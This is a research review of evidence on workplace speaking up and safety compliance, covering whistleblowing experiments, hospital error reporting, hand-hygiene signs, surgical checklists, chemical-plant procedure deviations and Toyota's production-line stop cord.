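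The third study was an experiment that in effect tested wording. Each of 116 people believed they were working online with five teammates for a prize of $300, but the researchers wrote all the messages. Some participants received a message from their leader about doing things the right way and sharing any problems afterwards. Others received one about winning. A teammate then admitted to looking up answers online, which was against the rules, and three others either objected or congratulated him. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether any issues had come up and counted how many mentioned the cheating.

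About 47% of participants reported the cheating. The leader's ethical message made no significant difference on its own. When teammates had objected to the cheating, the message roughly tripled the odds that a participant would report it, but the estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a tenfold increase. When teammates had welcomed the cheating, the message had no significant effect. A well-phrased appeal from a leader may therefore need visible support from colleagues to work.

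Fear of retaliation again helped to explain the pattern, but a belief that reporting was futile did not. This is weak evidence that futility is unimportant at work, because Mayer and colleagues measured that belief only in this experiment, where participants answered a direct question and would never see their team again. An employee who has watched managers ignore three earlier reports has much more reason to give up on reporting than these participants did.

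### Reducing the risk instead of describing it

A laboratory experiment at the University of Hamburg tested protections for whistleblowers that were guaranteed by the rules of a game, so participants didn't have to trust a promise. In each round, a student playing a manager could embezzle money from a third party, and a student playing an employee could report it. The manager then chose whether to cooperate with the employee or take some of the employee's money. Under immunity, the manager could not take money from an employee who had reported. Under anonymity, the manager learned of a report only after making that choice. The experiment measured how 147 students behaved when playing for real money.

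| Protection | Employees who reported embezzlement | Employees who reported an honest manager | Managers who embezzled | Rounds with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 40% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 46% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 58% |

In the experiment, immunity significantly increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, while anonymity alone had no significant effect on either. Immunity also increased false reports, because employees could file them to stop the manager from taking their money. Managers cooperated less when employees had both immunity and anonymity than when they had anonymity alone. Everyone played without immunity first, so practice may explain part of immunity's effect. Real companies also rarely reward false reports so directly.

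A study in a Bangladeshi clothing company compared protection with a friendlier approach. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For some, the system automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints. A supervisor who saw a complaint could then never be sure that the worker had made it, but the researchers could still work out the overall rate:

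true rate = (recorded rate − automatic rate) ÷ (1 − automatic rate)

For example, if the system turned 20% of answers into complaints and 25% of the records showed a complaint, the true rate would be 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 6%.

This deniability increased reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8% of workers, and reports of physical harassment by 290%, from 1.5%. Building rapport with workers before the sensitive questions had no significant overall effect. Workers reported their own experiences, but in a survey rather than through a complaints procedure. The comparison suggests that fear of exposure had kept many workers silent, and that building rapport did little to reduce that fear.

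### Messages that encourage reporting

Companies can also tell staff why reporting matters. In *The power of framing*, Novaro, Nasi and colleagues (2023) gave civil servants in Milan messages, some stressing the costs of staying silent and others the benefits of reporting, then described a supervisor who was absent from work without good reason. The results, based on 716 people's stated intentions, supported prospect theory, which predicts that people respond more strongly to potential losses than to equal gains.

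The researchers also invited those who chose the strongest response to write the report they would send. Only 47 people wrote one that included their reasons for reporting. That is about nine in each of the five groups, too few to compare the messages reliably on this stricter measure.

Novaro and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Doberstein and Charbonneau that addressed the belief that reporting is futile. It found that public servants had more confidence in their whistleblowing system after learning how many disclosures it had received and resolved in the past year. Greater confidence may not lead to more reporting, but this kind of message has an advantage over a warmer tone because it gives staff evidence that someone acts on reports.

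There appear to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 field experiments on how the wording of a message affects reports of misconduct. The closest study is *Encouraging employees to submit ideas* (Klein, 2025), a registered trial at a German company with 527 employees. Half were to receive a neutral letter asking for ideas, and half a letter adding that the company wanted everyone to feel safe and would treat answers with appreciation. The main outcome was the number of ideas submitted, and submitting an idea takes less courage than reporting a supervisor. The registration lists no results. If 10% of staff responded to the neutral letter, almost 19% would have to respond to the other letter for the trial to detect the difference reliably.

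### What more reports reveal about a company

If a company receives more reports after changing its policy, it may have more misconduct or staff who are more willing to report it. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, which describes a 2018 draft of the paper, a one standard deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% lower settlements. In that draft, "use" covered the number of reports, the detail in them and how often managers followed them up.

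These results are evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, but they don't show that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Well-run companies may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. Only 8% of the reports concerned workplace safety, while 55% concerned human resources issues such as harassment.

Report counts also depend on which reports a company includes. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and supplied Stubben and Welch's data, found a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees at organisations that tracked reports made outside the hotline and website, and 1.06 at those that didn't. Clients of Safecall, a British provider, received one report per 365 employees in 2025, up from one per 520 in 2020, according to its *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). Safecall suggests the rise could reflect greater confidence, changes in risk or wider cultural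 and media influences.

In the Hamburg game, the number of reports was misleading. Employees reported most often when they had both protections, which was also when managers embezzled least. They reported in 58% of those rounds, but only 8% of managers had embezzled, so most of the reports were false.

If a company sent two versions of a policy to randomly chosen groups of staff, a difference between the groups in reports that investigators upheld would mostly reflect willingness to report. But reports are rare. At 1.06 per 100 employees a year, a company would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase within a year.

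## What gets hospital staff to speak up?

A low count of drug errors in a hospital can mean that staff make few errors or that they admit to few. Companies that count reports of misconduct have the same problem. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leaders and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more.

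Edmondson's study covered eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators searched for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. The rate of errors that harmed a patient or could have ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, 159 also returned a questionnaire. Units where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Units where staff rated their unit's performance more highly also tended to have higher error rates (0.76).

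Edmondson argues that better-led units had higher error rates because their staff were more willing to reveal errors, and the investigators could count only those that came to light. Good management is unlikely to have caused more errors. The link with coaching was strong for errors known only because someone had volunteered them (0.79) and weaker for errors that also showed up in the charts (0.31). Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which staff had no reason to hide, were unrelated to leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit was clearly out of place.

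However, the sample was only eight units, so a correlation has to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the questionnaire's measure of willingness to report reached only 0.55. The difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be due to chance. Better-led units also intercepted more errors, so their staff may have been better at noticing errors, not just more open about them.

Either way, the count is a poor guide to which units are safest. Outside investigators did not solve the problem, because they still relied partly on what staff wrote down or told them. Edmondson thinks most real workplaces have no feasible way to separate the errors people make from the errors someone detects. A hospital that rewarded units for low counts could reward the managers whose staff were most afraid to report errors.

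Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said she was treated like a naughty toddler. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson told the magazine that such differences appear between wards of the same hospital and depend largely on particular doctors and nurse managers. Wards in one hospital normally have the same written policies, so the wording can't explain why nurses admit errors on one ward and hide them on another.

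### Doctors who ask for other people's views

Rank also affects who feels able to speak. In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed 1,440 staff (46% of those contacted) in 23 newborn intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors reported more psychological safety than nurses, and nurses reported more than respiratory therapists. The published correlations imply that doctors scored about half a standard deviation higher than the other two groups, or 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

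The gap was smaller in units where the doctors in charge showed what Nembhard and Edmondson call leader inclusiveness, meaning words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. Nurses and therapists rated the doctors on this, for example on whether they asked for input from other professions. The researchers did not ask doctors to rate themselves, since people may think they are inclusive when their colleagues do not.

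Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in average psychological safety between units, but most of the overall variation was between people in the same unit. Across individuals, a unit's inclusiveness accounted for only about 8% of the variation in psychological safety (a correlation of 0.29, and 0.29² = 0.08). A welcoming senior doctor may therefore raise the average while many nurses on the unit still feel unsafe.

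Staff in units with more psychological safety also said they were more involved in efforts to improve care. The outcomes are all survey answers, and nobody observed whether a nurse who felt safe challenged a doctor. The measures also overlap, because a nurse who says that doctors ask for her input is likely to say that people can bring up problems. The units had all joined a programme to improve their care, so their staff may have been unusually receptive.

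Nembhard and Edmondson argue that leaders have to invite contributions explicitly, because staff who have rarely been asked for their views will assume nobody wants to hear them. They also argue that the invitation won't be enough unless the leader responds constructively to what people say. If they are right, a hospital can put the invitation in a policy, but the response has to come from whoever hears the concern.

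In a Belgian study, researchers surveyed 54 nursing teams in four hospitals about whether head nurses acted in line with the safety expectations they had given their staff, then examined error reports six months later. The title of Infection Control Today's article gives the main conclusion, *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*. The delay makes the direction of cause a little clearer than in a single survey, but reported errors are hard to interpret for the reason Edmondson gives.

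### One word on a hand-washing sign

The hospital experiments that come closest to testing wording alone are about hand washing, not speaking up. In *It's Not All About Me*, Grant and Hofmann (2011) put signs above soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." A second changed only "you" to "patients". A third, written by the hospital's managers, read "Gel in, wash out."

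In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the three signs to 66 dispensers. Cleaning staff who did not know the hypothesis weighed the bags of soap and gel to measure how much people used in the two weeks before the signs went up and in two weeks afterwards. In the second experiment, nine months later, each sign about diseases went up in four hospital units, and trained nurses secretly watched whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient.

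| Sign | Soap and gel used, before | Soap and gel used, after | Hands cleaned, before | Hands cleaned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects you | 35.5% | 34.0% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Protects patients | 37.3% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2% | 40.1% | not tested | not tested |

The first experiment is good evidence that the patient sign worked. Gel use rose by 17 percentage points, a 45% relative increase, and ended significantly higher than with either of the other signs. Use at the other dispensers hardly changed, so staff had not just switched dispensers. Patients or a few enthusiastic staff could have used some of the extra gel, so Grant and Hofmann then observed people directly.

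The second experiment is less convincing. The increase under the patient sign was significant and the change under the personal sign was not, but that doesn't establish a difference between them, as Gelman's warning about such comparisons makes clear. The better test is to compare the two changes:

(89.2 − 80.7) − (79.7 − 80.0) = 8.8 percentage points

With 567 observations, the standard error of this figure is about 7.1 points, so z is 1.2 (p ≈ 0.2). Comparing only the rates after the signs went up gives a stronger result (p = 0.05). But the observations came from just eight units, and people in the same unit tend to behave alike, so both calculations understate the uncertainty.

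Grant and Hofmann also report that the patient sign significantly increased hand-cleaning among doctors, from 72% to 93%, but it also rose from 73% to 88% among doctors who saw the personal sign. Each percentage is based on only 16 to 29 observations, too few to show that doctors responded to one sign more than the other.

The researchers suggest that the patient sign worked because health workers feel invulnerable, having often skipped hand-washing without falling ill, but see patients as fragile. The experiments did not measure these beliefs. If this explanation is right, the sign worked by giving staff a better reason to wash their hands, which is a change in content and not only in tone.

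Both experiments lasted only two weeks after the signs went up, and staff may stop noticing a sign they pass every day. Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues ran a much longer trial in 58 units of nine American veterans' hospitals (*Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, 2019). All their signs emphasised benefits to patients, partly because of Grant and Hofmann's results. They randomly assigned units to keep the same signs for about six months, change them monthly or change them weekly. Observers in the corridors recorded whether staff cleaned their hands, and used a cover story to hide their purpose.

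The signs made little difference. Staff cleaned their hands on 48.9% of entries to patients' rooms before the trial and on 50.1% during it. For exits, the figures were 63.8% and 65.2%. In the units that changed signs every week, hand-cleaning declined over the trial, although Vander Weg and colleagues note that this could be due to chance.

This trial was not a replication, because no unit had signs about protecting staff. It also had no group that kept its old signs, so it compared the new signs with an earlier period. Even so, the result for room exits casts doubt on whether patient-focused signs generally work as well as they did in the first hospital. The estimated immediate change for exits was between a fall of 10.6% and a rise of 5.8%, in relative terms, whereas Grant and Hofmann's second experiment found a rise of more than 10%. The estimate for room entries was too imprecise to rule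 out a rise of that size.

People's opinions of a reminder are not a reliable substitute for such observations. *Adapting the WHO hand hygiene ‘reminders in the workplace’*, a study of World Health Organization (WHO) posters in maternity settings, found that 91% of ratings of the posters' clarity were good or excellent, compared with 72% of ratings of their effectiveness in promoting the importance of hand hygiene. Both figures are perceptions, but the gap suggests that health workers distinguish between understanding an instruction and having a reason to follow it.

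A hospital could apply Grant and Hofmann's idea to speaking up with a notice such as "Reporting a near miss protects the next patient." The notice might have less effect than a hand-washing sign, because hand-washing takes a few seconds and offends nobody, while a nurse who reports a surgeon still has to work with him. But health workers may need a reason like this more when the act is harder.

### Practising how to object

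Simulations avoid the problem that Edmondson encountered, because researchers create the mistake themselves and know exactly when someone could have objected. In *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) used a simulation to test a workshop on speaking up. At a simulation centre in Boston, 71 practising anaesthetists took part in a realistic case in which they faced problems caused by a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist.

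The workshop did not improve how participants spoke up. The outcome was observed behaviour, which is more informative than a survey of whether people felt more confident after the course. But with about 35 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so a large improvement is unlikely but a moderate one is still possible.

The result also applies to experienced specialists, who may have settled habits. Junior doctors or nurses might gain more from learning how to word a challenge to a superior, or less because they have more to lose. The finding is discouraging for the question of wording, because a workshop gives people far more help than a paragraph in a policy. A paragraph that merely encourages them to speak up is unlikely to achieve what the workshop could not.

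### A checklist that gives everyone a turn

Another approach is to make speaking part of the procedure. The WHO's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role. The surgeon then describes the critical steps, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. A nurse who has doubts about the equipment doesn't need the courage to interrupt, because the team expects to hear from her at that point.

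Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths and complications both fell by more than a third. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

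| Hospitals | Patients or operations, before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| The four in high-income countries | 1,898 and 1,980 | 0.9% to 0.6% | 10.3% to 7.1% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The results for deaths conflict less than they seem to. It is fair to compare Ontario with the original study's hospitals in rich countries, where the fall in deaths was not statistically significant and fewer than 20 patients died in each period. The Ontario figures are also compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the small fall was real, about 60 fewer patients died in the three months studied. The results for complications conflict more, although Urbach and colleagues took their complication figures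 from administrative records, which are less reliable than the original study's direct follow-up.

### Did the way hospitals adopted it matter?

The Ontario hospitals and the original eight did not use quite the same text, although the contrast between their results is often taken to show that the same text can succeed or fail depending on how an organisation introduces it. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that supplied their checklists, 79 used a Canadian version, nine had written their own and four used the WHO's. The original eight hospitals had also translated or adjusted theirs. Results in Ontario did not vary much with the version used, but four hospitals are too few to show whether the WHO's wording was better.

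The original hospitals and those in Ontario differed more clearly in adoption. Each original hospital had a local project leader and its administration's support. The researchers told the leader where the hospital's care was deficient, then helped with training through a video, a conference call and a visit. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of special programme or education, but the province didn't require formal team training.

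Public reporting also gave Ontario's hospitals a reason to record the checklist as complete, whether or not the team had a real conversation. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures. He also thought three months was too soon to see an effect, and that regulators should not mandate a practice until its value is beyond question and it has become the norm.

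Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall among the others. Teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are already in greater danger, so this difference is weaker evidence for the value of proper use than it appears. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the poor outcome among patients without a complete checklist.

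The checklist may also never have worked as well as the 2009 study suggested. That study had no comparison hospitals, and its staff knew that researchers were collecting data. Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown the checklist to be effective. Their own Ontario study also compared periods before and after adoption, so neither result can settle the question. A response published by Longwoods warned that the Ontario study could do patients a disservice, but two of the people who wrote the response had led the 2009 study's work in Toronto and had a stake in its findings.

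Neither study measured speaking up, so any benefit could have come from the checklist's other items. At one of the original hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Better use of antibiotics could explain most of that hospital's improvement, even if staff were no more willing to speak up.

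Another hospital in the study fits the communication theory better. Its staff already completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that rate did not change. Yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, more than chance would easily explain. The introductions and briefings may have caused the drop, but Haynes and his co-authors could not measure how often staff did them. A change unrelated to the checklist could also explain it.

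### Guardians for people who can't tell their manager

In England's National Health Service, the trusts that run hospitals have Freedom to Speak Up guardians, whom staff can approach if they don't feel able to raise a concern with their manager. The service also has a national speaking-up policy for trusts to adopt. Where trusts use the same text, its wording can't be the main reason staff feel safer at some trusts than at others.

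The number of cases guardians receive is even harder to interpret than Edmondson's error counts, because a high number can also mean that staff are afraid of their managers. A ward where nurses raise problems directly with the sister in charge would be a healthier place to work but would produce few cases.

The annual NHS Staff Survey helps a little because it has separate questions on whether staff feel safe to speak up and whether they are confident the organisation would address their concern. A friendlier policy might improve answers to the first question for a while, but answers to the second are more likely to depend on what happened to the last person who raised a concern. A trust could learn more by following up a random sample of cases raised with its Freedom to Speak Up guardian and publishing how many led to a change on the ward.

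## What gets factory staff to follow procedures and report faults?

A worker who fills a rail car with chemicals follows a written procedure of about 30 to 40 steps, from inspecting the empty car to disconnecting the hose and completing the paperwork, whereas a hand-washing sign covers one act that every nurse already knows how to do. The wording of such a procedure should matter more than that of a code of conduct, because workers can consult the procedure while they do the job. The Behavioural Insights Team's *EAST for Safety* (2019), a guide to safer workplaces, advises companies to simplify their procedures because clear and simple wording "often results in a significant increase in compliance".

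*Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations* (Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar, 2026) cites an analysis of US Chemical Safety Board reports in which procedural factors contributed to about 44% of serious chemical processing incidents. Procedural factors can include wrong or missing procedures, as well as workers ignoring good ones.

### Warning symbols that backfired

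Many procedures contain hazard statements, which warn of a danger and explain how to avoid it. For example, a procedure might include "The hose may be under pressure. Open the bleed valve before disconnecting it." To make these statements stand out, companies often add a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark, draw a box around the text or highlight it. The guidelines for these designs come from research on warnings on consumer products, such as ladders or bleach.

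Camille Peres, Joseph Hendricks and their colleagues at Texas A&M University tested whether the same designs work in procedures. In *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures* (2021), they report a laboratory study and a realistic simulation in which participants carried out tasks using written procedures. The researchers varied the design of the hazard statements and observed whether participants took the protective step.

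Boxes and highlighting did not improve compliance, nor did adding more design elements. In both experiments, people were less likely to take the protective step when the hazard statement had an alert icon. "It's not just that the icon didn't help, it made performance worse," Peres told Vital Record in *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements*.

The team had planned the first experiment only as a trial run for the simulation, and Peres wanted more data before presenting such a surprising result. Her caution was sensible because testing three design elements that have no effect, each at the usual 5% threshold, gives a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of at least one false alarm. The chance that an element with no effect would then produce a significant result in the same direction in a second experiment is only 2.5%. Peres says her group has since replicated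 the finding, but she also wants other researchers to try it with different procedures and workplaces.

Nobody has established why the icon did harm. People may see yellow triangles so often that they ignore them, as they do advertisements on a web page. Or they may notice the triangle, feel they have dealt with the warning, and go on to the next numbered step. If either explanation is right, making "Open the bleed valve" its own numbered step would be safer.

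The content of the symbol may not matter either. In *Symbol Designs And Signal Words*, Peres, Thomas and Tharpe varied whether a symbol showed the hazard, its consequence or how to avoid it, and this made no difference to whether participants took the protective step. They also tested workers' knowledge by asking what "caution" and "warning" meant. Few knew the correct definitions, so most readers will miss the distinction a writer makes by choosing one word over the other. By American convention, "warning" means that a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone, while "caution" means that it could cause a minor or moderate injury.

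Research on laboratory signs is more encouraging. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports a study in which redesigned warning signs raised compliance rates by 37.8% and comprehension by 30.4%. The new signs were also 35.9% better at attracting attention, but this matters less for a document that someone is already reading. Study participants may also look at signs more carefully than laboratory staff who pass them every day.

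### How often workers depart from the text

To find out how closely workers follow procedures, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar attached cameras to the hard hats of 14 experienced operators at a petrochemical company in the southern United States. The operators filled rail cars and trucks with chemicals, and the cameras recorded 1,422 steps across 40 procedures. Three researchers then compared each step with the written instructions.

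The operators did 32.9% of the steps differently from the text. In about 15% of steps they changed the order, in about 10% they used another method or tool, and in about 8% they left out a step or added one. These figures involve some judgment, because all three researchers initially agreed on only 75% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion. The operators also knew about the cameras, so they may have followed the text more closely than usual.

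Managers may not realise how often workers depart from procedures. In *The realities of procedure deviance*, Mendoza, Liu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 workers who used procedures at a chemical plant and 13 administrators at several of the same company's sites. They asked the workers how often they themselves departed from procedures, and the administrators how often workers did.

| Basis for the figure | What it measures | Average |
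|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Share of steps done differently | 32.9% |
| Workers' estimates | Share of the time they deviated | 30.8% |
| All administrators' estimates | Share of the time workers deviated | 19.8% |
| Administrators who relied on error reports | Share of the time workers deviated | 5% |

The camera figure and the workers' own estimate measure different things, although they look similar. A worker who does one of 35 steps out of order has departed from 3% of the steps but has not followed the procedure exactly.

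Mendoza and her co-authors describe the workers' estimates as much higher than the administrators'. However, both groups gave answers ranging from 0% to 90%, so the averages are imprecise:

t = (30.8 − 19.8) ÷ √(33.5²/26 + 24.5²/13) = 11.0 ÷ 9.5 = 1.2

A gap of that size could easily be chance. The 5% figure comes from only three administrators, but there is good reason to expect a low number from error reports. They leave out departures from procedure that cause no trouble and, as with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units, those that staff prefer not to disclose.

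### Is every departure a problem?

One worker told Mendoza and colleagues that his procedure required him to inspect the bottom of a rail car and open the hatches there, then climb up and open the others. He preferred to finish all the work at ground level before climbing. Other workers add checks that the procedure doesn't require. A simple measure of compliance would group an operator who checks a valve twice with one who never checks it, because both depart from the procedure.

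Ashraf and colleagues sort the departures from procedure into routine habits, ways of saving time and extra safety measures. The researchers call these adaptations rather than violations, partly because the operators completed every task successfully.

Seeing 40 filling operations go well is weak evidence of safety. If something goes seriously wrong in one operation out of a thousand, a researcher who watches 40 has only a 4% chance of seeing it. Even a failure rate of 7% would produce 40 successes in a row about one time in 20. Workers have the same trouble judging their own shortcuts, because years without an accident can make a dangerous habit seem harmless.

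The study gives companies a reason to find out what a departure from procedure involves before they rewrite the rule or punish the worker. If the order of two inspections doesn't matter, for example, companies can let workers choose it. If it does, they can briefly explain why in the procedure, so that experienced workers don't think the order is arbitrary.

### Why workers stop using procedures

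For *Investigating written procedures in process safety* (2017), Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues interviewed 72 workers at nine sites, including refineries, chemical plants and an offshore drilling vessel. About half mentioned outdated procedures, and about half mentioned procedures with too much information. One worker thought his 50-page procedure could be ten pages.

Procedures tend to grow because companies add precautions after accidents without checking whether the older instructions are still needed. Workers at two of the sites had a saying that procedures are "written in blood". Each addition may be reasonable, but together they can make the most important steps hard to find.

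Some workers suggested printing critical warnings in bold or red. Highlighting did not help in the hazard-statement experiments, so that idea is worth testing before adopting it. Cutting the 40 unnecessary pages might do more than highlighting to make warnings visible.

The workers described some problems that shorter text would not solve. Rain soaked their paper copies, and thick gloves made pages hard to turn. At some international sites, workers relied on colleagues to translate technical English. In emergencies, when it is hard to read any document, many preferred to act from training and check the procedure afterwards.

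Familiarity with the task matters too. In the interviews by Mendoza and her co-authors, 12 of the 26 workers said they departed from procedures more often on frequent tasks, and 14 said they did so less often on infrequent ones. Some experienced workers wanted a checklist instead of full instructions. A checklist would suit someone who fills rail cars every day and mainly needs a reminder, but a new employee would still need the full instructions.

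Administrators and workers also differed over what makes a procedure good. Eight of the 13 administrators wanted it to be detailed, compared with nine of the 26 workers. Eight administrators wanted an emphasis on safety, which no worker mentioned. Four workers wanted the procedure to include the paperwork required by law. One said that combining the procedure and the paperwork had saved a lot of time on a task that used to take almost half an hour. That change reduced the work of complying rather than describing the same work more clearly.

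*Worker safety goes beyond human error*, by Callie Rainosek, describes a larger survey by Hendricks and Peres. Workers who rated their procedures more highly used them more, departed from them less and had fewer accidents and near misses. The quality of the procedures predicted these outcomes better than workers' characteristics, such as experience or attitudes to compliance. But a procedure's usefulness was the best predictor of whether workers used it, even after the researchers accounted for quality.

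These are correlations based on workers' own judgments, so they don't show what causes what, and the same is true of Kaptein's survey of American workers. Still, the distinction between quality and usefulness fits the interviews. A worker on their five-hundredth rail car can learn nothing new from a procedure even if it is accurate and well written.

### Following a procedure out of fear

Most of the workers Sasangohar and his co-authors interviewed used procedures partly because they feared losing their jobs or being punished. One said that with everything he did, he thought about whether it could get him fired, and that having the procedure with him removed that worry. After using the procedure five times, he looked only at the equipment tag numbers.

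Fear can therefore get a worker to carry the document without reading much of it. Researchers distinguish deep compliance (trying to achieve a procedure's purpose) from surface compliance (doing enough to appear compliant). In a survey reported in *Exploring the relationships among safety leadership, safety climate, psychological contract of safety*, employees who rated safety leadership and safety climate higher also reported more deep compliance. Safety climate is staff's shared impression of how much their company really values safety, for instance when a delivery is late.

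The survey, which relied on employees' self-reports, also found fewer bad safety outcomes among people who reported more surface compliance. Doing only what a procedure requires can still prevent an accident if the procedure is good. It helps less when the procedure is wrong, because someone then has to notice the problem and tell the people who can change it.

### Reporting that the procedure is wrong

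Workers often notice problems with procedures. About a third of those Sasangohar and colleagues interviewed described knowing of problems but leaving the procedures unchanged, because they did not understand how to get a change made or trusted their own experience more. One admitted that he had not updated faulty procedures or warned new employees about them, and that this had caused problems.

Just under half of the workers could name someone to whom they reported mistakes in documents, and many didn't know what happened next, though reporting such a mistake should be easier than reporting a supervisor for fraud. Changes took from a few days to three years. One worker wrote four procedures and waited almost a year for approval. Seven people signed off on the final versions, which were no longer what he had written.

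*One Procedure Change Process, Two Interpretations*, by Mendoza, Smith and colleagues, also found that workers and administrators at a large petrochemical company had contrasting views of how procedures were changed. Managers who believe the system works may take a lack of change requests to mean that the procedures are fine.

It would help if the company named the person who handles requests for changes, set a deadline for replies and showed workers the final wording before it took effect. This would help more than a friendlier invitation to suggest changes, which would do little for someone who has waited a year for a reply. If a step in a procedure is dangerous, the company also needs a way to suspend it that day.

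### Stopping the production line

Toyota, the Japanese carmaker, built a quick response to faults into production. *Quantum JIDOKA* traces this principle, called jidoka, to a loom that stopped as soon as a thread broke, invented by Sakichi Toyoda, the father of the company's founder. Stopping at once prevented the loom from weaving more faulty cloth and showed the operator where to look.

On a car assembly line, a worker who finds a fault pulls a cord or presses a button. A light and a sound call the team leader, who comes to help. If they can fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line keeps moving. Otherwise it stops. *SLAE–CPS* lists the four parts of the process:

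1. Detect the problem.
2. Stop production.
3. Correct the immediate fault.
4. Find the root cause and prevent it from happening again.

Suppose a worker finds that a bolt won't tighten. She pulls the cord, and within a minute someone comes to look at the bolt. She doesn't have to decide whether the fault is serious enough for a formal report, find the right manager or argue that the line should stop. The team leader may replace the bolt, then discover that a whole box has damaged threads and send it back to the supplier. That gives the worker a good reason to pull the cord the next time she doubts a part.

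General Motors could study this system from 1984, when it began making cars with Toyota at a joint factory in Fremont, California. The cord is easier to copy than the practices that support it, because a factory also needs enough team leaders to answer calls, time to investigate causes and managers who don't treat every stop as lost output. If supervisors shout at the first worker who pulls a cord, the others will learn to let faults pass, even if the instruction "Pull the cord if you see a problem" is identical to the one in a factory where the system works.

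### "Zero harm" and missing injuries

Some companies try to change attitudes with a slogan. A common one on British construction sites is "zero harm", which expresses a firm commitment to safety but contains no instructions. A builder might take it as permission to stop dangerous work, or as a sign that managers don't want to hear about injuries.

A falling injury count could reflect better safety, less reporting or both. Less reporting is more likely if the company rewards crews for going a month without an injury. A carpenter who cuts his hand on the 29th day can bandage it himself and save everyone's bonus. Production pressure also discourages reporting, even without a bonus, because filling in a report takes time and may stop the job.

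Serious injuries help to show whether a fall in recorded injuries reflects safer work or less reporting, because a broken leg is harder to hide than a cut. Suppose a large contractor records 400 minor injuries and 40 serious ones in the year before it adopts the slogan, then 200 minor and 39 serious ones the next year, with the same amount of work. The fall in minor injuries is probably due to less reporting rather than safer work.

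Deaths are even harder to hide, but there are usually too few to compare. If two groups of sites employ equal numbers of people and are equally dangerous, seven deaths will split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time. Contractors with the slogan may also take on larger and riskier projects, or may have adopted it after a bad accident. A construction company could learn more by comparing its injury records with first-aid supplies and confidential interviews.

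### Giving workers a part in safety

Experiments with whole companies have produced better evidence for changing how people work together. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports an experiment involving 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, in which researchers encouraged owners or managers to collaborate with workers on safety. The encouragement increased safety training and reduced the rate and severity of accidents, without an increase in the number of workers.

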